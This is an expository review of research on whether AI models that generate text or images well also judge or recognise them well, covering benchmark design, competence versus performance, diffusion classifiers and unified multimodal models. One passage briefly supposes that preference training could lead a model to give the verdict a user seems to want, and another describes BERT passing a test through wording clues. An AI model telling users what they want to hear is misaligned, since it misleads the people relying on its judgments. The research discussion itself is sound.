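*GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, is an example of better practice. Seven people with work experience judged each of 1,200 scenarios. They received the same instructions as the models, except for the reply format, and the researchers included attention checks throughout. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test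 differed from the model's.

### A test that would survive these problems

A fair test could start with 500 new questions that have checkable answers, none of them chosen because a model had failed on it. The same model would answer every question and, in separate queries, judge answers to them, with the same limit on reasoning for both tasks. People can't forget a question they have just answered, so each person would answer half the questions and judge the other half. Different people would get different halves, so that every question was both answered and judged. People would have equal time for the two tasks and receive the same instructions as the model.

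For judging, each question would come with one right and one wrong answer. The answers would come from a mixture of people and models, and an editor would rewrite them all in the same style so that the judge couldn't pick the right one by favoring AI text or spotting an odd-looking option. Experts would then check that the editing hadn't changed whether any answer was right. The judge would see each pair in both orders. It would also mark single answers as right or wrong, with half of them right, so that researchers could separate its sensitivity from its leniency.

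The researchers would also repeat each judgment, because a single trial can't show whether a wrong verdict is a consistent mistake or one that changes at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes a judge's agreement with other judges from its stability when given exactly the same comparison again.

This design suits the human-comparison claim better than the own-score claim, because the model and the people take the same tests, and any effect of format applies to both. Researchers would compare how well the model judges answers with how well people do who answered questions as well as the model did. They should identify those people using a separate set of questions, since some will match the model on one set by luck. With 500 questions and judging scores near 75%, the model would have to score more than about 5 points below people for the difference to be statistically significant,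 and somewhat more once variation between people is included.

The own-score claim has no equally neutral test, because only the judging score depends on the format. Jiang and colleagues came closest by drawing both scores from the same answers, but in their test a model shows a reversed gap only if its choices are worse than random. The judge with a d′ of 1 chooses much better than random, so it wouldn't show a reversed gap even if it wrote far better than it judged by any other standard.

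## What a failed judgment shows about understanding

Suppose a model takes a fair test, writes answers as good as people's, and still judges answers worse than they do. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't understand what it writes. The scores alone don't establish that, because the argument needs two further assumptions, in steps 2 and 4:

1. The model writes good answers about a subject but often misjudges other answers about it.
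2. A model that had the knowledge needed to judge those answers would rarely misjudge them.
3. So the model lacks that knowledge.
4. Understanding the subject requires that knowledge.
5. So the model doesn't understand the subject.

### Knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour

Step 2 assumes that a model's behaviour reveals what it knows. Linguists have long distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language, which Chomsky (1965) called "competence", from the use of that language in actual situations, which he called "performance". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

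Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make the same distinction, as psychologists do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. When researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, he learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Tests that avoided the physical obstacle revealed hidden knowledge in the babies but not in the chimpanzee.

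Researchers disagree about whether language models can make performance errors at all. Hu and Levy cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it recover from a mistake as they help a person. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes evidence against this from an experimental model that could repeat an internal computation before choosing a word. The model had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", so it could solve the problem, but only with enough computation.

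Unequal instructions can also make models look less competent than people. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which researchers excuse people's slips but expect near-perfect scores from models.

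A wrong verdict can therefore be weaker evidence of ignorance in a model than in a person. Suppose that people who know a subject misjudge 2% of two-option questions through carelessness, while people who are guessing misjudge 50%. A wrong verdict is 25 times as likely from someone who is guessing. If a model that knows the subject misjudges 30% because it handles the format badly, a wrong verdict is only 1.7 times as likely from a model that is guessing. Asking more questions would distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 50%, but it wouldn't distinguish this model from one that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, because that model would also misjudge 30%.

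If every failure could count as a performance error, though, no test could show that a model lacks knowledge. Harding and Sharadin's definition, which appears in *Just aware enough* (2026), limits this excuse by saying that a model has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under appropriate conditions. Firestone describes a failure that suggests missing competence. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when they had to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. They had the same two possible answers as people, and blurred vision couldn't explain why they did worse. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million examples.

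The conditions can also be too easy. A prompt with worked examples may teach a model the rule instead of showing that the model already knew it.

### Three diagnoses of a wrong verdict

When a model gives a wrong verdict, it may lack the relevant knowledge, have it but not use it in this task, or use it but misreport the result. The networks that couldn't compare shapes probably lacked the knowledge.

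A model can have knowledge that it doesn't fully use. One example comes from clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small network that first memorised its training examples and then developed a general method, which treats numbers as angles on a circle. Researchers switched off different parts of the network to measure how well the general method and the memorised answers each worked alone. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the memorised answers kept interfering with the general method until further training removed them.

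Something similar happens when language models judge logical arguments. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found a mechanism that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content and can outweigh the first. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits.

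A model can also retrieve a fact too late to use it. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of asking a model to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models readily identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, but they may do so too late in the computation to look up his mother.

Misreporting is harder to demonstrate. A model might reach the right verdict and then write the wrong option number. This may be why Llama 2 7B chose better among its own trivia answers when it wrote out its choice instead of giving its number. Training that rewards answers people like could also lead a model to give the verdict a user seems to want. The philosopher Ben Levinstein asks what it would even mean to say that ChatGPT thought one thing and said another.

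These observations would help to tell the diagnoses apart:

| Observation | Knowledge missing | Present but not used | Used but misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task, or a probe, reveals the knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altering the knowledge inside the model changes its verdict | Nothing to alter | Little or no change | Yes |
| Changing only the form of the reply corrects the verdict | No | No | Yes |

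None of these methods is conclusive alone. A probe can miss knowledge that the model stores in an unexpected form, or it can learn the task from its own training examples. Changing the form of the reply may also change how the model reaches its judgment.

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on its internal information is to alter that information. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers did this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the model. When researchers edited those numbers to change the colour of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. But towards the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on this information and more on simpler rules.

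Most of the evidence on judging belongs in the table's first row. The davinci models' probabilities showed knowledge of grammar, and the probe in the hidden-knowledge study found facts that models never wrote, but neither result shows whether the models used that knowledge when giving a verdict. There isn't even first-row evidence for GPT-4's score of 19% on the XSUM summaries. These cases therefore don't prove step 3, that the model lacks the knowledge.

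### Exams designed for people

A defender of the model could reply that its good answers already prove that it understands, since similar answers would convince us about a person. Mancoridis and colleagues reject this inference, because a human exam only has to expose the few misunderstandings that people have. If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that language models might hold, and Fₕ is again the human set, the same exam is valid for models if

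Fₗ = Fₕ

The abstract of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" claims that exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is too strong, because an exam has to expose whatever misunderstandings models have, whether or not people share them. Suppose a model classifies a poem as a haiku only if it mentions a frog. Few people would make this mistake, but an exam that asked the model to classify a haiku about snow would still expose it. The exam is invalid only if a model can answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

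Models can pass tests of understanding by using clues in the wording. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote, and the statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT scored almost as well as people. But words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement, and when researchers changed the test to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

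Newer models also sometimes give a right answer with the wrong explanation. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people with three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles in which a grid of colours changes according to a hidden rule. Melanie Mitchell, whose group ran the study, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the final grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. However, the human data were incomplete, and a model may not have used the rule it stated to solve the puzzle.

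Mancoridis and colleagues accept that even on an exam that is invalid in this sense, a model scoring 95% on a sample of questions should score about 95% on others of the same kind. But the score doesn't support conclusions about different tasks, such as judging someone else's answers.

The argument made by Mancoridis and colleagues also weakens the case that models lack understanding. If models go wrong in unfamiliar ways, so that a good answer is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, a bad answer may also be weaker evidence of misunderstanding. A person who writes a good article and then chooses a summary that names the wrong city probably wasn't paying attention or didn't understand the article. A model might choose the same summary because of its style. Mancoridis and colleagues would still count this as a misunderstanding under their strict definition.

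### Understanding in parts and degrees

Step 4 depends on what understanding is. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer its questions satisfactorily. This definition leaves open which questions belong to the subject. If "Is this proof valid?" is a question about geometry, a model that writes good geometry proofs but can't check them understands only part of geometry.

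van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a more practical view: people attribute understanding to each other because it helps them predict behaviour. By this standard, it is misleading to say that a model understands a subject if this leads people to expect good judgment that the model doesn't have. But it may still be useful for predicting what the model will write.

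Mitchell and Krakauer consider whether models might have a different kind of understanding. They argue that human understanding relies on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things work and what causes what. Language models may instead rely on huge numbers of statistical correlations, which could make them well suited to problems that require a lot of stored knowledge. On this view, a poor judgment may show only that a model lacks humanlike understanding. But calling its abilities another kind of understanding doesn't explain why it writes well but judges badly, or predict which judgments it will get wrong.

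The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for the ability to do something well without understanding it. Chomsky used "competence" differently, to mean underlying knowledge. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds even though no termite has a plan of one. A model might similarly write good stories without understanding them. But Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of many competences, so a model that judges badly could still comprehend something.

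Beckmann and Queloz look for such parts inside models and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, one Claude model had an internal feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A model understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT did with the board. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that unites many facts, as the network did with clock arithmetic.

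Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models contain a "motley mix" in which these mechanisms work in parallel with memorised answers and crude shortcuts. A model may therefore give a wrong verdict because a shortcut prevailed over a sound method, and even a right verdict may have come from a shortcut or a memorised answer. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for simpler, more general explanations, which makes their understanding more trustworthy.

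Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method merely because people don't use it, since a method should be judged by whether it works generally. That is a good reason not to require models to think like people, but it doesn't justify crediting a model with understanding when it often uses a shortcut instead of its general method.

We can test these positions on fluent speakers who can't state a rule of grammar. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Nobody concludes that they don't understand English, so step 4 fails if the knowledge in question is the ability to state rules. Foreign learners can recite a rule correctly and then break it in conversation, which suggests that even in people a correct definition doesn't prove understanding. Both cases are easy to describe if understanding has parts,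 since each speaker has a part that the other lacks. But the fluent speaker can hear that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, so the comparison helps to defend a model that can't explain its correct verdicts, but not one whose verdicts are wrong.

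## Whether an image generator can recognise what it draws

GPT-4 could write an article and then answer test questions about it, but the leading image generators of 2023 could only generate images. The image experiments in *The Generative AI Paradox* therefore used Midjourney to generate the pictures and other models to judge them.

The first judges were CLIP and OpenCLIP, two families of models that score how well a picture matches a caption. They saw two pictures and had to choose the one that fitted the caption better. In the easy pairs, the wrong picture was a successful drawing of some other caption. In the hard pairs, it was one of Midjourney's own failed attempts at the same caption, with a subtle mistake that people could spot. The captions came from four sets, which ranged from descriptions of ordinary photographs (COCO) to deliberately difficult requests (DrawBench):

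| Caption set | Midjourney drew a match | OpenCLIP, easy pairs | OpenCLIP, hard pairs | People, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 100% | 69% | 94% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

OpenCLIP's 85% on DrawBench, quoted at the start, is the average of its easy and hard scores. It scored 69% on the hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%. That corresponds to recognising the right picture about 38% of the time and guessing otherwise.

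The comparison favoured people in one way, because West and colleagues kept only the pairs on which three workers agreed. This removed the pictures that people find ambiguous but not the ones that confuse OpenCLIP. Still, people averaged about 26 points more than OpenCLIP on the hard pairs. The selection could explain that gap only if people would have struggled with a great many of the discarded pairs.

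In a second test, models answered 1,871 questions about Midjourney's pictures, such as whether an object was there, what colour it was or what stood next to it. People scored 96% to 98%, depending on the caption set. BLIP-2, a fairly simple model for answering questions about images, scored 85% to 91%. Two more advanced chatbots did worse. BingChat scored 80% to 87% and Bard scored 56% to 74%, even though the scores left out questions they refused because the picture showed people.

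### Why the judge has to be the artist

Midjourney drew the images but took none of these tests, and the judges generated no images, so a judge's mistake doesn't show that Midjourney would have made it too. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to the image experiments. The results can still support a human-comparison claim about the image AI of 2023 as a whole, but not the own-score or weak-link claims, which are about two abilities of the same model.

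The choice of CLIP also matters, because CLIP models are known to often ignore word order and to have trouble counting objects and telling where they are. A CLIP model may score a picture of a red cube and a blue ball about as highly for "a blue cube and a red ball" as for the right caption. Many of the subtle mistakes in the hard pairs may have been of this kind, so CLIP's weaknesses may explain part of the drop from 100% to 69%.

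### Using a generator as a classifier

Most image generators are diffusion models, which draw by removing noise. In training, developers mix random noise into a captioned picture, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts, over many steps.

Two papers from 2023 used the same skill to classify pictures: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. Their idea is that a caption which fits the picture should help the model to predict the noise better than one which doesn't. A diffusion classifier works like this:

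1. Pick a noise level t and a random noise pattern ε, and mix the noise into the picture x to get a noisy picture xₜ.
2. Run the generator on xₜ once with each candidate caption c, and record the noise it predicts, ε̂(xₜ, t, c).
3. For each caption, square the differences between the real and the predicted noise and add them up.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, and average each caption's errors.
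5. Choose the caption with the smallest average.

In symbols,

Chosen caption = the c that minimises the average, over t and ε, of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Li and colleagues use a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog that resembles a Samoyed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph had only three pixels and the noise was (0.5, −1.0, 0.8). With the caption "Great Pyrenees" the generator predicts (0.3, −0.9, 0.6), which gives an error of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09. With "Samoyed" it predicts (0.2, −0.8, 0.6), for an error of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.17. Two more rounds of noise might give this:

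| Noise pattern | Error with "Great Pyrenees" | Error with "Samoyed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The classifier chooses "Great Pyrenees". As with the real photograph, the errors vary far more between noise patterns than between captions, so the classifier has to test both captions with the same noise. If it tested "Great Pyrenees" with the second pattern and "Samoyed" with the first, it would choose the wrong caption, with an error of 0.17 against 0.52.

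By Bayes' theorem, if every caption is equally likely beforehand, the most probable caption for a picture is the one that makes the picture most probable. A diffusion model can't calculate that probability exactly, but its average prediction error serves as a substitute, with a smaller error meaning a higher probability. A diffusion classifier therefore compares something like internal probabilities, as researchers do when they compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two sentences, and doesn't require the generator to state a judgment. It also avoids the problem of rare words making a sentence less probable, because the picture stays the same and only the caption varies, so an unusual caption isn't penalised just for being unusual.

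In early tests, Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, beat the strongest CLIP-style models on Winoground, a test whose paired captions use the same words in a different order. It did worse than such models at ordinary object recognition. Clark and Jaini tested Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, and found them about as accurate as CLIP across a wide range of datasets. On pictures whose surface texture contradicts their shape, Imagen made less than half as many errors as CLIP. But the method is slow. Stable Diffusion took 18 seconds to identify the breed in one pet photograph, and about 1,000 seconds to choose among a thousand categories.

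### A better generator that classified worse

Jeong and colleagues applied the method to three versions of Stable Diffusion: 1.5, 2.0 and the newer 3 Medium. They used ten existing benchmarks with 33 tasks. Most of the tasks were about the objects in a picture and their colour, shape, position or number. CLIP models usually did better than the generators, except on questions of position.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium draws complicated scenes much better than its predecessors, yet it averaged 39% on these tasks, while the earlier versions averaged 43%. On VisMin, one of the ten benchmarks, each item has two pictures and two captions, and the model must match both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. When the captions named different objects, version 3 Medium scored 46% and the two earlier versions scored 79% and 80%. But when the captions differed in where the objects were, it scored 44% and the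 earlier versions scored 19% and 13%. CLIP models scored below chance on these location items, at 8% or 9%, because a model that ranks the same caption higher for both pictures gets no credit for the item.

The averages may make the link between drawing and recognising look weaker than it is. The benchmarks use photographs and computer-made scenes, while version 3 Medium draws in a narrow style, with glossy, sharply focused objects in the middle of the frame. The model might recognise things well only in pictures that resemble its own.

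### Its own pictures and another generator's

Jeong and colleagues built a test, SELF-BENCH, from pictures that the generators had drawn. Each version of Stable Diffusion made four pictures for every caption in an existing set, for a total of 2,212 pictures per version. Three people checked each picture, and it counted as correct only if all three approved. The share of correct pictures was 32% for version 1.5, 37% for version 2.0 and 69% for version 3 Medium.

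Each generator then had to match the correct pictures with the captions behind them. For "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the wrong options replaced "left of" with "right of", "above" and "below". These are the results for version 3 Medium, with OpenCLIP for comparison:

| Type of caption | Chance level | Drew correctly | Recognised in its own pictures | Recognised in version 2.0's pictures | OpenCLIP, on 3 Medium's pictures |
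|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 1% | 98% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Two objects | 1% | 77% | 98% | 63% | 98% |
| Colour of an object | 10% | 84% | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| Colours of two objects | 1% | 63% | 95% | 53% | 55% |
| Position | 25% | 28% | 89% | 42% | 35% |
| Number of objects | 25% | 72% | 91% | 57% | 96% |

Version 3 Medium recognised more than it could draw in every row when judging its own pictures, but less than it could draw in four of the six rows when judging version 2.0's. A generator's score as a judge depends on which model made the pictures, just as GPT-4's marking of trivia depended on whose answers it was given.

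The row for the colours of two objects also shows how using separate models to draw and judge pictures can mislead. Version 3 Medium drew 63% of these pictures correctly. It recognised 95% of the correct ones, while OpenCLIP recognised 55%. A study that used OpenCLIP as the judge, as West and colleagues did, would therefore have reported a reversed gap of eight points.

Across models and tasks, generators that drew a larger share of pictures correctly also tended to recognise a larger share of their correct pictures, with a correlation of 0.77. This is evidence against a weak link between drawing and recognising, at least for a generator's own pictures. But some of the scores used to calculate the correlation are based on very few pictures. For captions about position, version 1.5 drew only 6 out of 400 pictures correctly.

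Keeping only correct pictures was necessary, because otherwise a generator would be marked right for matching a bad picture to the caption it had failed to draw. But the main results therefore show how well generators recognise their successes, not whether they can spot their failures. The hard pairs in the Midjourney experiment did test whether failures could be spotted, but only with other models as judges.

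A generator may also be able to pick out its original caption without recognising what the picture shows. People rejected 394 of the 400 pictures that version 1.5 drew for captions about position. Version 1.5 still matched 49% of the 400 to their original captions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The other two generators matched 29% and 36%, and five CLIP models matched between 24% and 34%. Version 1.5 apparently detected traces of the caption that the other models could hardly detect. This isn't surprising, since a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, as also happens with text.

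Generators did better on correct pictures than on all pictures, from which Jeong and colleagues reasonably conclude that they don't simply choose the caption used to draw the picture. But the figures for version 1.5 suggest that this is part of what they do. The scores on a generator's own pictures may therefore overstate what it can recognise, and some of the fall on another generator's pictures may come from losing traces of that caption rather than from the change of style.

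### Which noise levels to count

Part of the fall comes from how a diffusion classifier averages its errors across noise levels. With very little noise, the generator restores almost the same picture whatever the caption, so the errors don't show which caption is right. With a lot of noise, it draws over the original picture. Only the levels in between are useful, and they vary with the model and the task. On some of version 2.0's pictures, version 3 Medium got nothing right at more than half of the noise levels.

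Jeong and colleagues therefore gave each noise level its own weight:

Weighted error of caption c = Σ w(t) × (error of c at noise level t), summed over all levels

They learned the weights from 5% of each benchmark and used another 5% for validation. Version 3 Medium's score then rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching colours to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a test of position. The reweighted version 3 Medium beat both older versions, which gained much less from reweighting.

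The weights came from labelled examples, so the scores no longer come from the generator alone. But the weights followed a simple curve with only four adjustable numbers, which can't hold much knowledge about colours or positions. The information must already have been in the generator's errors, and the plain average hid it. This is a fairly clear case of knowledge that is present but not used. It also undermines the comparison of 39% with 43%, because the classifier drew out less of what the newer model had learned.

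### Answering with a picture

A generator can also show what it recognises by drawing it. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They trained Nano Banana Pro, one of the company's image generators, a little further to turn a photograph into a colour-coded version of itself, and named the result Vision Banana.

If the prompt tells Vision Banana to colour a skateboard pure yellow, a program can find the skateboard by looking for yellow pixels. To measure depth, the researchers gave each distance from the camera its own colour, so a program could convert the colours back into metres. Vision Banana could still draw, and people preferred its pictures to those of Nano Banana Pro 53.5% of the time and its edits of existing pictures 47.8% of the time.

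In April 2026 they reported that Vision Banana had beaten specialist models on several tests. One was Cityscapes, in which a model assigns every pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 categories, such as road, person or sky. For each category, the score is

Overlap = (pixels in both the model's region and the true one) / (pixels in either)

Averaged over the categories, Vision Banana scored 69.9% and SAM 3, Meta's model for marking out objects, scored 65.2%. Neither was trained on Cityscapes. A specialist model that was trained on it scored 84.2%.

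For depth, the score is the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. Vision Banana averaged 0.929 over four datasets, and Depth Anything 3, a specialist model, averaged 0.918. Each model scored higher on two of the four, and Vision Banana's lead depends on one set of indoor scenes, where it scored 0.917 against 0.838. However, Depth Anything 3 uses information about the camera, which Vision Banana did not have.

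Gabeur and colleagues see these results as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro "already possessed internal representations for visual understanding", and that the extra training only unlocked them. The training data supports this. The new examples made up a very small part of the training mixture, and none came from the benchmarks. The depth examples were all computer-generated scenes, yet Vision Banana did well on real photographs. Teaching a model from scratch to judge distances in photographs would presumably take more training than this.

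But extra training can teach a skill as well as reveal one, and here it changed the model itself, not just four numbers. Even a small share of a huge training mixture can contain many examples. Other Google models had labelled the training pictures for the tasks that involved marking out objects, so Vision Banana may have learned some of its skill from their labels. A better test would give the same extra training to a similar model that had never learned to draw and measure how far behind it ended up.

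Even if Nano Banana Pro could recognise images beforehand, that ability may not have come from learning to draw, because Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, which also answers questions about images. Stable Diffusion only draws, so it is a better test of whether learning to draw teaches a model to recognise images.

On two of the benchmarks, Vision Banana had help from a language model. SA-Co/Gold gives a model a photograph and the name of an object, and in most cases the object isn't there. Vision Banana hadn't been trained to leave a picture blank, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first decided whether the object was present. The generator therefore didn't do this basic part of recognition itself. Together they scored 47.5, well above the next-best model that hadn't trained on this kind of data (24.6) but below SAM 3, which had (54.1).

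On the other, ReasonSeg, the prompt describes its target indirectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the target and passed Vision Banana a plain description. SAM 3 also used Gemini and scored 77.0 to Vision Banana's 79.3, so the comparison is fair, but Gemini did much of the reasoning. Vision Banana had no such help with Cityscapes or depth, so those results are better evidence of what the generator can do. However, all of these tests used existing images, so they don't show whether Vision Banana would detect a mistake in a picture it had drawn.

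## Models that both draw pictures and answer questions

The experiments with Midjourney needed other models as judges because Midjourney could only draw. A unified multimodal model answers questions about images and also produces them, so researchers can compare the two abilities within one system. How much the two abilities have in common depends on the model's design.

### Two ways of encoding a picture

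A unified model usually has a language model at its centre. An encoder turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers and passes these to the language model. Some models draw by producing image tokens one after another, much as they produce words, and others use diffusion.

Answering questions about a picture and drawing one need different information. A model can recognise a dog without storing the position of every hair, but redrawing the photograph takes much more detail. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Generation Knows* that many unified models therefore have two encoders. For answering, they use one like CLIP, which keeps mostly a picture's general meaning. For drawing, they often use an autoencoder, which learned to compress and rebuild pictures and so keeps more of their shapes, textures and positions.

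Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, has one image encoder for drawing pictures and another for answering questions about them. BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, has two encoders as well as separate branches of the network for the two tasks. Such a model may hold information in a form that it can use for only one of the tasks.

### The same question in words and in pictures

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, a model asked which animal is often used in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans can write "mouse" or draw one. In a counting question, the model is shown three ducks and two birds and has to swap the quantities. GPT-5-mini marks every answer right or wrong.

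These are the results for five of the 11 unified models, with the score in words first and the score in pictures second:

| Model | World knowledge | Counting | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% / 68.0% | 25.0% / 10.0% | 73.0% / 56.1% | 95.7% / 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% / 62.6% | 19.0% / 1.0% | 61.3% / 30.5% | 73.4% / 77.7% |
| BAGEL | 88.2% / 58.5% | 17.0% / 8.4% | 35.7% / 5.4% | 59.2% / 75.7% |
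| OmniGen2 | 86.2% / 35.5% | 9.3% / 3.5% | 17.2% / 4.4% | 9.6% / 55.6% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% / 92.7% | 10.6% / 3.6% | 36.8% / 1.4% | 62.1% / 46.6% |

Models scored higher when answering in words than in pictures in 40 of the 44 model-task pairs. Three of the four exceptions were in instruction following, and the fourth was in counting, where pictures led by less than a point. If answering in words counts as understanding, most of these results show models understanding better than they generate.

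When a model scores higher answering in words than in pictures, that doesn't always mean it failed to use something it knew. One question asks who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. A model needs only Gabriel García Márquez's name to answer in words, but it needs to know his face to draw him. The grader also rejects any picture that looks copied from the reference image, and no similar rule applies to answers in words.

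The GPT-Image-1 scores may reflect a comparison between two different models, because in the paper's illustrated examples GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and GPT-Image-1 drew the pictures. Both commercial image models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

### What the gap score measures

Wang and colleagues also give each model a gap score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a larger gap. They start from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from a test's difficulty:

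Probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues estimate one ability for words and another for pictures. If D is the difference between them, then

Basic gap = |D| / (1 + |D|)

They then raise the gap for models that often fail in both forms and lower it for models that often succeed in both:

Log-odds of final gap = log-odds of basic gap + 2 × (share wrong both ways − share right both ways)

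Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly in words and 80% in pictures, with 80% right in both forms and 10% wrong in both. Another answers 20% correctly in words and 10% in pictures, with 10% right in both forms and 80% wrong in both. If the two forms are equally difficult, D is about 0.81 for both models, ignoring the smoothing in the full method. But the gap score is 17 for the first model and 77 for the second, so a high score may mean that a model is bad at both tasks.

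The score also doesn't show the direction of the gap, because the formula uses the absolute value of D. Only the separate percentages show which way the gap runs. BAGEL scored 57 on both world knowledge, where it did better in words, and instruction following, where it did better in pictures.

### Could grading explain the better pictures?

The instruction-following scores imply that this category has 94 questions. Gemini's lead for pictures is therefore four questions, which luck could easily explain. BAGEL's lead is about 16 questions and OmniGen2's is about 43, so those leads need another explanation.

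The written version may be harder to get right. In one question, the model sees a kitchen scene and must either describe it after someone removes a fruit knife or draw it with no fruit knife. A picture necessarily shows whether the knife is there. A good description of the changed scene might not mention the knife, but the grading instructions reject a written answer that leaves out the intended change.

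The two versions of a question can also give the model different amounts of help. A physics question from the reasoning category asks what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over the right side. The picture version states that the water rises on the right, so the model only has to draw it.

The grader's overall accuracy can't rule out a bias of this kind, because GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers and the 16 disagreements could be concentrated in one category. A second AI grader produced similar gap scores, but it would share any bias that came from the questions or the grading instructions.

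OmniGen2's score of 9.6% on instruction following when answering in words probably reflects trouble with this type of question more than a general inability to understand pictures. It answered 86% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in words, and the other ten models scored between 50% and 96% on instruction following. OmniGen2 may have described the original picture instead of the changed one, as one of the published wrong answers does.

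Grading and wording could plausibly explain BAGEL's 17-point lead, but they are less likely to explain all of OmniGen2's 46-point lead. A better test would use a model to caption each picture, then grade the captions and the written answers by the same rules.

### Teaching a fact to one side

Researchers can test more directly whether drawing and answering questions rely on shared knowledge by teaching a model a fact through one task and testing it on the other. Wang and colleagues taught three open models to swap the names of common objects, such as "microwave oven" and "rice cooker". Training the models to answer with the swapped names hardly changed what they drew, and training them to draw the swapped objects hardly changed their answers. When the researchers taught the models about unfamiliar objects instead, a little more knowledge transferred between the tasks.

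*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of a reversed gap. The researchers trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw invented people and patterns. For the people, they used 600 portraits, each with an invented name. The models then drew people with the right hair, eyes and accessories, but barely beat guessing on multiple-choice questions about those features.

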